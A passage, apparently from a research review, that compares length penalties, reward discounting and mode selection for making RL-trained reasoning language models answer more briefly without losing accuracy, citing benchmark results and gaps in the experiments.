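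Mildly penalising length can improve accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of different strengths. In many cases, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. With a length penalty, the largest model solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems using about 6,600 tokens per answer, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without one. The unpenalised objective is accuracy, so training without a penalty had not found the best policy for that objective. The penalty must have made learning easier. But for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty did as well as the best penalty or slightly better.

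Nohara and colleagues also found that as answers grew longer, a model's most common answer to a problem was more often right, but its individual attempts differed from that answer more often. A developer who lets the model answer many times and takes the most common result may therefore want longer reasoning than one who relies on a single attempt.

One of the penalties tested is stronger on problems that the model usually gets right. Kassenaar and colleagues object that a fixed discount pushes equally for brevity on easy and hard problems. This is not quite true of the optimal policy, which would reason longer wherever reasoning helps more. At γ = 0.9999, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 justifies about 6,900 extra tokens, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 justifies about 540. But a trained model may fail to make this distinction, as the losses on AppWorld suggest.

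Kassenaar and colleagues instead let the model choose between three modes at the start of each answer. The two shorter modes have token limits of 1,024 and 3,000, their own discounts, and higher starting rewards. The long mode has no discount and no token limit of its own. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 41% fewer tokens than before training, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

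None of these experiments compared plain discounting with an explicit length penalty on the same model. Ayoub and colleagues compared plain discounting only with undiscounted training, and Nohara and colleagues did not test it. Yang and colleagues leave the interaction between discounting and length penalties to future work. The experiments also used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and Ayoub and colleagues allowed at most 4,096 tokens per answer. The results may not carry over to larger models working on longer tasks, especially since the harm from γ = 0.95 on AppWorld grew with model size, from 3 points at 4 billion parameters to more than 13 at 35 billion.
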